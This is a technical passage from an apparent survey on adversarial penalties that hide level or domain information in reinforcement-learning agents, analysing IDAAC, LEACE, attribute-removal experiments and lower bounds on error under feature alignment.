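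When Denton and Birodkar trained their model without the adversarial loss on videos of rotating objects, the pose features also captured the object's identity. On videos of two bouncing digits, the loss removed so much information that the model could no longer match positions to digits, so they had to give the digits different colours. The method also assumes that an object's pose is not distinctive to one video. In a game, a layout that occurs in only one level would violate this assumption, and such a penalty would push the features to hide that layout even if the actor needed it.

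Denton and Birodkar's printed discriminator loss also has the same pair in both terms, although their text and diagram describe pairs from the same video and pairs from different videos. The IDAAC paper's error may have come from this equation.

*Mutual Information Based Method for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Video Representation* (2020) minimizes the mutual information between pose features at different times instead of training a discriminator. This would also penalize features that encode a fixed background. If half the episodes have a black background and half a blue one, the colour in one frame gives ln 2 = 0.693 nats of information about the colour in another, but none about which frame came first. The drawback for an agent is that the method would also penalize useful information that persists between frames, such as the position of a wall.

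Raileanu and Fergus tested the effect of changing the background. They collected 1,000 frames from 20 training levels and made ten copies of each frame with other backgrounds. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, the features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO trained on the same number of levels. DAAC was more robust than PPO even without the penalty, so the penalty may not be the reason for IDAAC's robustness. The feature distances also depend on the scale of each agent's features. The advantages predicted by DAAC and IDAAC changed less than the values predicted by PPO, but advantages are usually much smaller than values. The change in action probabilities did not differ significantly between agents. Raileanu and Fergus note that this last result is inconclusive because some Procgen actions are interchangeable. In Ninja, for instance, two different actions move the player to the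 right.

### Tasks in which progress matters

An order penalty conflicts with control whenever the best action depends on what has already happened. In Heist, an opened lock stays open, so frames that show it open must come later in the episode than frames that show it closed. The agent needs to know whether the lock is open to decide where to go next, but any feature that records this also reveals the order of the frames. IDAAC's return on Heist's training levels was 0.7 lower than DAAC's, which would be consistent with this conflict, although its return on unseen levels was 0.2 higher.

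Miner does not fit this explanation. The player digs through dirt, collects diamonds and then heads for an exit, so the remaining dirt and diamonds reveal the order of observations and determine the best move. Yet Miner had one of the clearest improvements on unseen levels. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the reward objective may be strong enough to preserve any feature the actor uses. The penalty would then mainly remove information about progress that has little effect on the actor's decisions. This would explain why the penalty did little harm in most games and why it made so little difference.

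The conflict can be mild when progress matters a great deal but only for a short time. In a task where the agent swings up a pole and then balances it, the pole hangs down at the start and stands upright later. The agent needs the pole's angle to choose the correct push, but the angle also reveals which phase came first. Suppose the swing takes the first 10% of the episode. A random pair of frames then has an 18% chance of including one from each phase, and the discriminator can order those pairs correctly. If the balancing frames all look alike and it has to guess on all the remaining pairs, it is right 59% of the time. The encoder has to discard far less information than it would in a game where the player moves steadily towards a goal.

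In an assembly line like Garcin and colleagues' example, the penalty would not hurt the actor's performance if defects were equally likely at every position. The actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective, and this would not reveal whether the part came early or late.

Raileanu and Fergus list the focus on remaining steps as a limitation because they do not expect it to help in every problem. They expect the largest gains in tasks with partial observability, a set of goal states and episodes of varying length, such as finding a way through different layouts. A robot with a draining battery may also have a goal and episodes of varying length, but it must track how long it has been running to decide when to recharge. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee that hiding progress is safe.

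### Later tests of DAAC

Later experiments have tested parts of the method, but not the order penalty. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran DAAC on all 16 Procgen games with ten seeds, but did not run IDAAC. Garcin and colleagues compared training objectives for the actor, including advantage prediction but not an order discriminator. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mainly from the original comparison.

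DAAC itself scored lower in the rerun, where Moon and colleagues measured an average of 136.7 ± 7.6 on a scale where PPO scores 100. The original scores average 169.0 when calculated the same way. Plunder accounts for 18 points of the 32-point difference. DAAC's return on unseen levels of that game fell from 20.7 to 5.6, close to PPO's 5.0. In Miner, DAAC scored 4.4, less than half of PPO's 9.2.

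The cause may be the hyperparameters, the settings that a designer fixes before training. Moon and colleagues used one set for all games and say that the original results used a different set for each. Raileanu and Fergus instead say in their appendix that they used the best overall values for the results in their paper. Their released code uses one set for every game by default, but it has a switch for slightly different settings that, according to the instructions, benefit some games. If the published scores did depend on tuning for each game, the small difference between DAAC and IDAAC would be even harder to attribute to the penalty.

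The rerun also casts doubt on the idea that value gradients harm the actor's features. Like DAAC, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) has separate actor and critic networks, but it periodically trains the actor's encoder to predict values. DAAC beat PPG by 162.3 to 152.2 in the original paper, whereas Moon and colleagues found PPG ahead by 160.3 to 136.7. Their own agent, Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient, uses a single encoder for the actor and the critic. It updates the critic less often than the actor, but on more data each time. It averaged 184.5 ± 5.2 without any penalty for revealing the level or the order of frames.

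Moon and colleagues attribute the harm to the critic memorizing its training data because it has too little from each level. They compared the gradients of PPG's critic for different states. As the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200, these gradients became less aligned, so an update that improved the prediction for one state did less to improve it for others. The gradients were more aligned in their own agent. Their explanation implies that an encoder can learn from values without overfitting if each update uses enough varied data.

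## What information the penalties remove and what they leave

Moon and colleagues improved generalization without using a discriminator, so a higher score on unseen levels does not show that a penalty has removed level information. Researchers have to examine the features to find that out. An ideal discriminator's loss would measure the level information that remains, but with a real discriminator, this information can survive in patterns the discriminator cannot detect, in earlier layers of the encoder, and in a separate critic. The features can also keep a misleading cue that is the same in every training level, because it does not help identify the level.

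### From the discriminator's loss to level information

Let p(l|z) be the true probability that a feature vector z came from level l, and let q(l|z) be the discriminator's estimate of it. The discriminator's average cross-entropy splits into two parts:

E[ −ln q(L|Z) ] = E[ −ln p(L|Z) ] + E[ ln p(L|Z) − ln q(L|Z) ]

The first part is the conditional entropy H(L|Z), the uncertainty about the level that remains once the features are known. The second is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Level information is defined as I(Z;L) = H(L) − H(L|Z), where H(L) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the features. Therefore

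discriminator's loss = H(L) − I(Z;L) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is zero for the best possible discriminator. H(L) is constant if the mix of levels in the data is fixed, so an encoder that maximizes the best discriminator's loss minimizes the information its features carry about the level. With 200 equally common levels, H(L) is 5.30 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). If the best discriminator's loss is 4.30 nats, the features carry one nat of information about the level, which is equivalent to narrowing 200 candidates to about 74.

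The mix of levels is rarely even in an agent's own data, because longer episodes contribute more frames. If an agent plays the 24-step and 50-step Ninja levels equally often, 32% of its frames come from the first and 68% from the second. A discriminator that ignored the features and always predicted these shares would have a loss of 0.630. The correct baseline for this loss is H(L), which is also 0.630 here and changes as the policy changes. Comparing the loss with ln 2 = 0.693 would wrongly suggest that the features contained 0.063 nats of level information.

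In practice, the KL term is positive because the discriminator's predictions don't exactly match the true level probabilities given the features. A weak discriminator therefore underestimates how much information the features contain about the level. With 200 levels, a loss of 5.30 (ln 200, the same as uniform guessing) can mean that the features reveal nothing about the level, or that they identify every level but the discriminator cannot decode them.

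### Why a discriminator at chance proves little

Suppose a feature is 0 in every frame from domain 0, and is 1 or −1 equally often in frames from domain 1. The feature identifies the domain perfectly, so it contains ln 2 nats of information about the domain. But a discriminator of the form sigmoid(wz + b) does best with w = 0, because a positive w helps with the frames at 1 exactly as much as it hurts with those at −1. Its loss is 0.693, the same as guessing. A network with one hidden layer could tell the two domains apart.

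Making the discriminator larger does not fully solve this, because the discriminator has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested how much of the hidden information remains. They trained a network on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment or whether the message mentioned another user, and used a gradient reversal layer to hide the writer's race, gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the hidden attribute from its features. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

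In the experiment on sentiment and race, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 rounds of training. The attacker had the same architecture and trained on the same messages, but it reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages that neither network had seen. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in percent for all four pairs of task and attribute.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
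|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Overfitting does not explain the result, because attackers still reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy on held-out parts of the training set. If the encoder had removed the information only from its training messages, attackers would have failed there. Using five discriminators at once lowered the recovery of race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its main task. Raising λ to 5 also kept the network from learning sentiment, while smaller increases made race easier to recover than before.

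How much such a leak matters depends on what the features are used for. Predicting a balanced two-way attribute with 56% accuracy requires at least 0.007 nats of information, and 64.5% accuracy requires at least 0.043. By this rough measure, the penalty removed most of the information the attacker could use. The remainder still matters in a hiring system that must ignore race. But an agent that has to recognize one of 200 levels before it can replay a route needs far more than 0.007 nats, so a leak of this size might do little harm there.

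Li and colleagues and Roy and Konidaris used plots of features as evidence of what their penalized agents' encoders had removed. A stronger test, like Elazar and Goldberg's, would train probes of several sizes on the frozen agent's features and evaluate them on held-out episodes, since neighbouring frames of one episode look almost the same. An agent trained without the penalty (λ = 0) would provide the comparison.

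### Erasing a concept with a formula

A designer can also compute the change to the features directly, without adversarial training. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can predict a label better than a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the label.

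One direction of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average feature vector. If all classes share the same average vector, the classifier has a single output there, and always guessing that output gives an average loss no higher than the classifier's.

To make the averages equal, LEACE applies

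r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that achieve this protection, LEACE changes the features least on average.

For example, suppose two features have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the domains differ only in the average of the first feature. Setting that feature to 0 in every frame would hide the domain from linear classifiers. LEACE instead replaces the first feature with its best linear prediction from the second, so a frame at (2, 1) moves to (0.5, 1) rather than (0, 1). The average squared change is 0.75 with LEACE and 1 with setting the feature to 0.

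In tests on the language model BERT, the LEACE formula reduced a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender from biographies to chance. Accuracy in predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than an adversarial method for the same linear problem.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. In the example with features at 0, 1 and −1, both domains already have an average of 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and a small network could still identify the domain of every frame. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point and therefore tests erased features with nonlinear attackers. It adds that some linear scores can still help rank examples even when the averages are equal. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect features from all nonlinear attackers without destroying other information, unless the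 designer knows in detail how the data were generated.

Linear protection would still be useful for some agents. In WAPPO's agent, the critic adds a single layer to the encoder, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If every level has the same average features, this critic must predict the same average value for every level. Its average predictions could not reflect that black Ninja levels are shorter than blue ones overall, although it could still respond to individual frames.

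The number of levels is a bigger obstacle. To hide K levels, LEACE removes up to K − 1 directions from the features. Hiding DARL's four backgrounds would remove at most three of its 50 feature dimensions. With 200 levels, the differences between the levels' average features would almost certainly span all 50 dimensions, so LEACE would give every frame the same features. With an adversarial penalty, the encoder can compute new features from the image, whereas LEACE can only edit the existing ones. LEACE would also need refitting as the agent learned, since both the encoder and the visitation distribution change.

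### Level information in Procgen agents

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then fitted a linear probe to the last layer that the actor and critic share. The probe identified the correct level for 49% of frames, compared with 0.5% for guessing. If the levels are equally common, this accuracy means that the layer's features carry at least 1.9 of the possible 5.3 nats of information about the level, and a nonlinear probe might find more. A penalty would therefore have plenty of level information to remove, but these agents were trained without one, so the experiment does not measure how much it would remove.

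For their later comparison of actor and critic features, Garcin and colleagues replaced the probe with an estimate based on distances. They sampled 4,096 frames from a trained agent's episodes, about 20 per level. For each frame, they found the distance in feature space to the third-nearest frame from the same level, then counted the frames from all levels within that distance. With 200 equally common levels and a count of m, the estimate for that frame is roughly ln(200 · 3/m). If only the three frames from the same level are within that distance, m is 3 and the estimate is 5.3 nats. If the levels are thoroughly mixed, m is about 600 and the estimate is 0. They then averaged the estimates over all frames.

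They also divided this figure by the level information in the images to find the share that the features retain. For PPO, a shared encoder retained 65%, a separate actor 52% and a separate critic 88%, which agrees with the 20% fall and 35% rise reported earlier. The actor's share fell only in PPO. Separating the networks raised it from 70% to 76% in PPG and hardly changed it in Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient. PPG's actor retains more level information than PPO's, yet PPG scores better. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to PPG's larger and more varied batches, from which the actor learns information about value that holds across levels.

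An estimate based on distances can miss information carried by small differences in a feature. Suppose 49 of an agent's 50 features vary independently of the domain with a standard deviation of 1, while the last is 0.1 in one domain and −0.1 in the other. The average squared distance between two frames is about 98, and the last feature contributes at most 0.04 of it. The estimate would be close to zero even though a linear probe, or the actor, could identify the domain every time by giving that feature a large weight.

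Plots of features share this weakness. T-SNE arranges points by their distances, so the two domains in this example would overlap completely. Reducing the features to two dimensions loses further differences. Separate groups in a plot, like those of the SAC agent in the DARL experiments, are therefore good evidence that the features carry domain information. The overlap in the plots for DARL and WAPPO is weaker evidence that their penalties removed this information.

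### Which auxiliary losses helped the actor

Garcin and colleagues also added four losses to the actor's encoder, and measured how the features and scores changed. One loss trained the encoder to predict advantages, and another trained it to recognize which observation follows from an action. A third used data augmentation, which altered the training images. The fourth was MICo, which arranges features so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. None of the losses was adversarial, so the study did not test whether a domain-confusion penalty reduces level information in an agent. The table shows the percentage of level information that the actor retained, with standard errors of two or three points.

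| Loss added to the actor | PPO | PPG | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 76 | – |
| Advantage prediction | 53 | 63 | No noticeable change |
| Data augmentation | 54 | 75 | Higher for both |
| Dynamics prediction | 61 | 71 | Higher for PPG, not for PPO |
| MICo | 85 | 86 | Generally lower |

The MICo results fit the view that level information harms the actor, since MICo increased level information in both agents and generally lowered their scores. The other results fit less well. Data augmentation improved the scores without clearly changing level information, and advantage prediction in PPG removed much of the level information without noticeably improving the scores. An adversarial penalty could likewise hide the level without changing the score.

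### Earlier layers and a separate critic

The penalty applies only to the features that the discriminator receives. Earlier layers can carry more level information, because each layer can discard information but cannot restore what earlier layers have lost. This is harmless while the actor receives only the final features, but the information can reach the actor if the designer connects it to an earlier layer, or if training continues without the penalty and later layers learn to pass the information on.

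Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated this with a text encoder made of a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that processes them in order. They combined parts from an encoder trained without a penalty and one trained against five discriminators. When both parts came from the penalized encoder, an attacker recovered race with 54.8% accuracy. When they combined its word vectors with the unpenalized recurrent network, accuracy rose to 67.8%. The penalized word vectors had evidently kept much of the information, and the penalized recurrent network had learned to suppress it. The combined encoder still predicted sentiment about as well as before, even though its parts came from separately trained networks.

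In an agent like IDAAC, the actor never receives the features of the separate, unpenalized critic, but the critic still influences it through the advantages used to train it. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate PPO actor had 37% more information about value than a shared encoder, although it wasn't trained to predict value. Both encoders kept roughly 90% of the value information in their images, but the separate actor's images contained more of it. This suggests that the critic's influence led the actor to states whose value is easier to infer from the image.

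Applying MICo to the critic alone also raised the share of level information in the actor's features, from 52% to 60%. A difference in states does not readily explain this rise, because the level was about equally easy to identify from the images whichever loss the critic used. The mechanism is unclear, but a designer who keeps level information in the critic should also probe the actor.

### A bound on the generalization gap, and a flaw in it

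The theoretical case for reducing level information rests on an upper bound that Garcin and colleagues give for the generalization gap:

gap ≤ √( 2D² · I(Z;L) / |L| )

Z stands for the actor's features and |L| is the number of training levels. D is large enough that every value lies between −D/2 and D/2. For a game with a highest return of 10, D = 20 satisfies this. With 200 levels and the maximum level information of 5.30 nats, the bound is √(2 · 400 · 5.30/200) = 4.6. Halving the level information lowers the bound to 3.3, a drop of only 29%, because the bound is proportional to the square root of the information.

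However, the bound is wrong if taken literally. A counterexample has 200 levels, each with its own wall colour and a door with its own six-digit code. Opening the door earns 10, and a wrong digit ends the episode. An agent that has memorized the code for each colour scores 10 on the training levels and almost 0 on new ones, so its gap is about 10. Its features cannot contain more than 5.30 nats about which of the 200 levels it is in, so the formula limits the gap to 4.6.

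The mistake is in what the information term refers to. The original theorem, from *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020), uses the mutual information between the whole set of training levels and the learned policy, or how much someone could infer about the set by inspecting the policy. A policy that stores 200 random six-digit codes contains about 2,760 nats of this information, which makes the bound 105. That bound is correct but useless, because the game's highest return is 10. Garcin and colleagues had already replaced the whole set with the identity of a single level in 2024, keeping the rest of the formula.

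The values of 4.6 and 3.3 therefore show how the formula behaves but do not limit the gap in any real game. Experiments provide better support for the link. In 2024, Garcin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.6 between level information and the gap across all Procgen games and several ways of choosing training levels. This correlation is substantial, but it does not establish that reducing the information shrinks the gap.

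### Why a smaller gap need not mean a higher return

The generalization gap also shrinks when an agent gets worse at its training levels. In an experiment by Bertran and colleagues on CoinRun with 500 training levels, a penalty on large weights reduced the gap from 2.27 to 2.07. The training return fell from 9.74 to 9.56, while the return on unseen levels barely changed, from 7.47 to 7.49. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the training return was even lower, at 9.14, but the return on unseen levels was 9.05.

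The 2024 experiments by Garcin and colleagues show the same problem when level information is the explicit target. They compared three ways of choosing which training level to play next:

- Under uniform sampling, every level is equally likely, and the probe's accuracy was 49%.
- Under value-loss sampling, the agent plays a level more often if its critic predicts poorly there. A critic that predicts a level perfectly has usually learned to recognize it, so this avoids levels the agent has memorized. The probe's accuracy was 35%.
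- Under information-based sampling, the agent plays a level more often if the probe finds it hard to identify. The probe's accuracy was 19%.

Information-based sampling reduced level information and the generalization gap the most, but it had the worst scores on unseen levels because the agents learned the games less well. Value-loss sampling reduced level information less but better balanced a small gap with efficient learning. A domain-confusion penalty changes the encoder rather than the choice of levels, so it may have different drawbacks. Still, the result is a reason not to choose λ by the discriminator's loss or the generalization gap alone.

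### The coin at the end of every level

Even an ideal discriminator could not tell training levels apart by a cue they all share, such as the background brightness in the earlier example. The game CoinRun illustrates a possible consequence.

In CoinRun, the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin, which is its only reward. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level in the standard game, so collecting the coin and running to the end earn the same reward in every training level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, is called goal misgeneralization.

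Training on more levels of the same kind does not prevent an agent from learning to move right instead of seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was placed at random, a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels and this agent in 59.13%. This agent did not seek the coin out and kept moving right after passing it, so its small advantage may come from getting killed or stuck less often. With so many training levels, memorizing individual ones is an unlikely explanation for this behavior. Measuring the usual generalization gap would not reveal the problem, because the unseen levels used to measure it also have the coin at the end.

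Changing the training levels does help. In the 2021 experiments, agents missed the coin on their way to the end less often when more training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to collect it anywhere. In both cases, running to the end no longer always earned the reward, so training corrected the behaviour.

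A domain-confusion penalty could work against the remedy of varying the coin's position between levels. The position then helps to identify the level, so the penalty pushes the encoder to discard it, even though the agent now needs it to choose a route.

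## When hiding the level prevents the best action

The best action can help identify the level, just as the coin's position can. Suppose an agent can only go left or right, and left is correct in 80% of the states it visits in level A but 20% in level B. If the penalty succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in both levels, so any policy that acts only on these features goes left with the same frequency q in both.

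In level A, the agent's error rate is at least |0.8 − q|. For example, if it goes left half the time when it should do so 80% of the time, it is wrong in at least 30% of states. In level B, the error rate is at least |0.2 − q|. These two minimums add up to at least 0.6 for any q, so the agent is wrong at least 30% of the time, averaged over the two levels. A larger network or longer training cannot change this.

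A single feature recording the correct direction would allow perfect play. But a discriminator could identify the level from that feature in 80% of frames by guessing A for left and B for right, so the penalty pushes the encoder to remove it.

### The level information in the best action

The same argument covers a penalty that only partly succeeds. Let T be the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of features. The agent's frequency of going left can differ between the levels by at most T, so

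error in A + error in B ≥ 0.6 − T

An agent that makes no mistakes therefore needs T to be at least 0.6. If the two levels are equally common, the best discriminator has an accuracy of ½(1 + T), which is at least 80% for such an agent. A discriminator with chance accuracy would suggest that the agent makes mistakes in this game.

With more levels and two actions, take the fraction of states in each level where "left" is the best action. The average error is at least the average distance between these fractions and their median. If the fractions are spread evenly from 40% to 60% across 200 levels, completely hiding the level makes the agent choose the wrong action in at least 5% of states.

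There is also a lower limit on level information. If the features Z are enough to determine the best action A*, they reveal at least as much about the level as the action does:

I(Z;L) ≥ I(A*;L)

In the left-right example, the limit is 0.193 nats out of a possible 0.693.

Garcin and colleagues call this "irreducible" information and illustrate it with their assembly line. They define the best features for the actor as those that allow optimal play with as few different values as possible. On the assembly line, this is a single accept-or-reject feature. If defects are more common in some levels than in others, so is the reject value, and the feature reveals something about the level.

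Lemma 4.1 generalizes the assembly line example. Under the lemma, the mutual information I(Z;L) between features and level is positive if the images reveal something about the level and some feature value is more or less common in one level than overall. The second condition is enough on its own, because the features are computed from the images and cannot reveal more about the level than the images do. The lemma therefore nearly restates what mutual information means, and the assembly line is a better reason to expect hiding the level to conflict with choosing the best action.

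Removing even a tiny amount of level information can cause many errors. Suppose 10% of parts are defective in one level and 30% in another. The accept-or-reject feature carries only 0.032 nats about the level, far too little for the agent to replay a memorized route. But T is 0.2, so an actor with perfectly matched features must misjudge at least 10% of parts on average. It could reach this minimum by rejecting 30% of parts in both levels, but it would then discard many good parts in the first.

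### The lower bound for classifiers

Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for classifiers with two labels. Let d be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits so that it runs from 0 to 1. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, then

source error + target error ≥ ½ ( d(labels) − d(features) )²

The proof has four steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two label distributions is at most the sum of three distances: from labels to predictions in the source, from source predictions to target predictions, and from predictions to labels in the target.
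2. The distance between source and target predictions is at most d(features), because the classifier computes its predictions from the features.
3. In each domain, the distance between labels and predictions is at most the square root of the error rate.
4. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the bound.

In the left-right example, the two label distributions have a divergence of 0.278 bits. With matched features, the errors must therefore sum to at least half of that, 0.139, whereas comparing frequencies directly gives a bound of 0.6. Nearly all of the gap between the two bounds comes from step 3. When the agent goes left half the time and is wrong in 30% of states, the distance between its actions and the best actions is 0.27, but step 3 replaces it with √0.3 = 0.55. This is about twice the actual distance, and squaring makes it about four times as large.

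Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. In their example of reversed labels, the bound is 0 although the errors add up to 1. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended the bound to any number of classes, which makes it relevant to games with more than two actions.

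Zhao and colleagues also trained a network with a reversed gradient to transfer between three sets of digit images in which the ten digits occur at different rates. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This pattern is consistent with the bound, but long training could also have reduced target accuracy for other reasons.

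### From wrong actions to lost reward

The argument also applies to an agent if we replace labels with best actions and weight each state by how often the agent visits it. If the features have the same distribution in every level, the policy chooses each action at the same rate in every level. It must then make mistakes if the best actions occur at different rates in different levels. This assumes that each state has one best action and that the policy uses only the current features. An agent with memory could avoid this limit, because the penalty compares single observations and the order of the features may still reveal the level.

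The number of mistakes does not determine how much reward the agent loses, however. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. Then

return lost = E[ Σ γ^t · ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode under the current policy. Each mistake counts by its cost. In the black Ninja level, standing still for one step costs about 0.01 out of a return of nearly 10, so seven such mistakes would cost about 0.07. If every mistake were fatal and the agent made one in 30% of states, it would survive 24 steps only about once in 5,000 attempts.

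The frequencies of the best actions can also change, because an agent's actions affect which states it visits, whereas a classifier's predictions don't affect which images it receives next. If the agent overshoots a goal on its left, it enters states where going right is correct, and the 80% frequency of going left as the best action in level A falls. The limit of 30% therefore applies to the current policy's states and has to be recalculated as the policy changes.

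### Identical views and wrongly matched states

A conflict can also arise when every action is equally common in every level. For example, two mazes may have junctions that differ only in wall colour, with the exit out of sight to the left in the red maze and to the right in the blue one. An encoder that hides the colour gives the actor the same features at both junctions, so an actor without memory cannot always choose correctly in both. The same problem affects a robot whose motors respond differently in simulation and in reality, because identical images may require different commands.

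In other cases, the encoder could hide the level without causing any mistakes, but it matches the wrong states. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the encoder shifts two intervals onto each other and reverses the labels. A better encoder would still add 1 to each source input but would map each target input x to 2 − x. Both domains would again fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, and the correct label would be 1 above ½ in both. The two encoders have the same source error and leave the discriminator at chance, so the training objective doesn't favor the better one.

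Visual Cartpole has a similar ambiguity. The pole leans left about as often as it leans right, so an encoder could swap the two directions in the target style and still match the feature distributions. The agent would then push the wrong way. Rewards would expose this error in an agent like DARL, which receives them with all four of its training backgrounds, but WAPPO receives no rewards in the target style that could correct it. WAPPO's high target scores show that it did not make this error, probably because it uses one encoder for both styles, which would need very different computations to mirror only one of them.

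### Acting without knowing the level

Hiding the wall colour lowers the return in the two training mazes, but it may help in a new maze, where the colour tells the agent nothing about the exit. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) gives a formal reason for this. After training on a limited number of levels, an agent cannot be sure how a new level works, even if it can see the whole state. The paper models this uncertainty as a probability distribution over MDPs that are consistent with the training data. Each episode takes place in an MDP M drawn from this distribution, and the agent is not told which one. The best policy maximizes

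E[ return of π in M ], with M drawn from P(M | training levels)

The paper calls this problem the epistemic POMDP, a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part is which MDP the agent is in. The policy that solves it may not be optimal in any single level.

One of the paper's examples is a game in which an agent guesses the label of an image until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, for a new image, "shirt" is correct with probability 0.6 and "coat" with probability 0.4. An agent with memory should guess "shirt" and then "coat", for an average of 0.4 wrong guesses. An agent without memory that always guesses "shirt" never finishes 40% of its games. It does better by guessing at random. If it says "shirt" with probability p, the average number of wrong guesses is

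0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p) − 1

which is lowest, at 0.98, when p is about 0.55.

During training, an agent that recognizes each image can always give the correct label, so it has no reason to learn what to do after a wrong guess. If a penalty hides the details that identify individual images, the agent faces the same uncertainty in training as in the test and can learn to vary its guesses. Its training return falls, but its test return may rise. This example is the strongest argument for hiding a cue that the agent needs on its training levels.

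A penalty could also prevent a better strategy. An agent with memory improves as it learns about the current level, for example by remembering that the left corridor was a dead end, but such facts also reveal which level it is in. If the agent's memory receives only the penalized features, the penalty trains those features to drop information about the walls as well as the colour, even though remembering walls helps in any maze.

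The paper's method, LEEP, trains several policies on different subsets of the training levels and links them to a combined policy, so that disagreement between the policies indicates uncertainty about the right action. It has no discriminator. The paper reports that LEEP generalized better than PPO in tests on four Procgen games.

### When hiding the level costs nothing

Hiding the level need not prevent the best action if the levels share the same hidden states and the agent visits each state as often in one level as in another. An encoder that outputs only the hidden state then hides the level completely and keeps everything the actor needs. Block MDPs with the same distribution of starting states can meet these conditions, because a policy that ignores appearance visits the same states equally often in every level. Early in training, the policy may react to the background, so visits can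 differ between levels, but this difference disappears as the features become invariant.

This describes DARL's tasks with still backgrounds and Roy and Konidaris's altered Procgen games, although WAPPO scored below PPO in hard-mode Maze.

Even if the levels don't share all their states, an encoder could hide the level by outputting only the best action, as long as each best action occurs equally often in every level. Neither shared states nor equal action frequencies guarantee that training will find such an encoder, because the wrong matches described earlier are still possible. A designer can check for unequal frequencies by counting a trained agent's actions in each level, but this only estimates I(A*;L), because the agent's actions may not be the best ones.

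### Comparing situations that call for the same action

Conditional alignment changes what the penalty asks for. Instead of matching all features across levels, it matches the features of states where left is correct, and separately those of states where right is correct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the resulting condition generalized label shift:

P(Z | Y = y) is the same in the source and the target, for every label y

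A feature that records the correct direction meets this condition perfectly, even though "left" is four times as common in level A as in level B. When the features determine the best action, their level information splits into two parts:

I(Z;L) = I(A*;L) + I(Z;L | A*)

Conditional alignment removes only the second part, which is level information beyond what the best action reveals.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under this condition, the source and target error rates add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any one label in the source. Suppose an actor in level A is wrong in 5% of the "left" states and 10% of the "right" states. Its overall error rates in A and B can then add up to at most 0.2. The actual rates are 6% in A and 9% in B, which add up to 0.15. When the overall feature distributions match instead, the sum is at least 0.6.

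A designer cannot get the best of both by adding the two penalties together. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that no encoder can achieve both kinds of alignment when labels occur at different rates, provided that no label's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others. The proof is short for two actions. Let α be the feature distribution for "left" and β the one for "right". Marginal alignment requires

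0.8α + 0.2β = 0.2α + 0.8β

which holds only if α = β, and then the features say nothing about which way to go.

A discriminator can be conditioned on the classifier's predictions and still have the same problem as an ordinary one. In a conditional domain-adversarial network, the discriminator receives the features multiplied by each predicted probability. If a classifier gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and its single feature is 2, the discriminator receives 1.8 and 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that their lower bound also applies to this design. Matching these products across domains also matches the average predictions, so the classifier has to predict each label equally often in both domains. A separate discriminator for each action, trained on balanced batches from the two levels, would avoid this.

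Even true conditional alignment does not rule out memorization. An encoder could identify the level in its early layers, look up the memorized action and output only that action. The features would meet the condition on the training levels, but the lookup would fail on a new level.

### Reweighting the levels

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also propose keeping a single discriminator and changing how much each source example counts. The weight of label y is

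w_y = P_target(y) / P_source(y)

With level A as the source, "left" gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and "right" a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After weighting, left is correct in 20% of level A's frames, as in level B. The discriminator then can't use the feature that records the correct direction to tell the levels apart, so the penalty no longer pushes the encoder to remove that feature.

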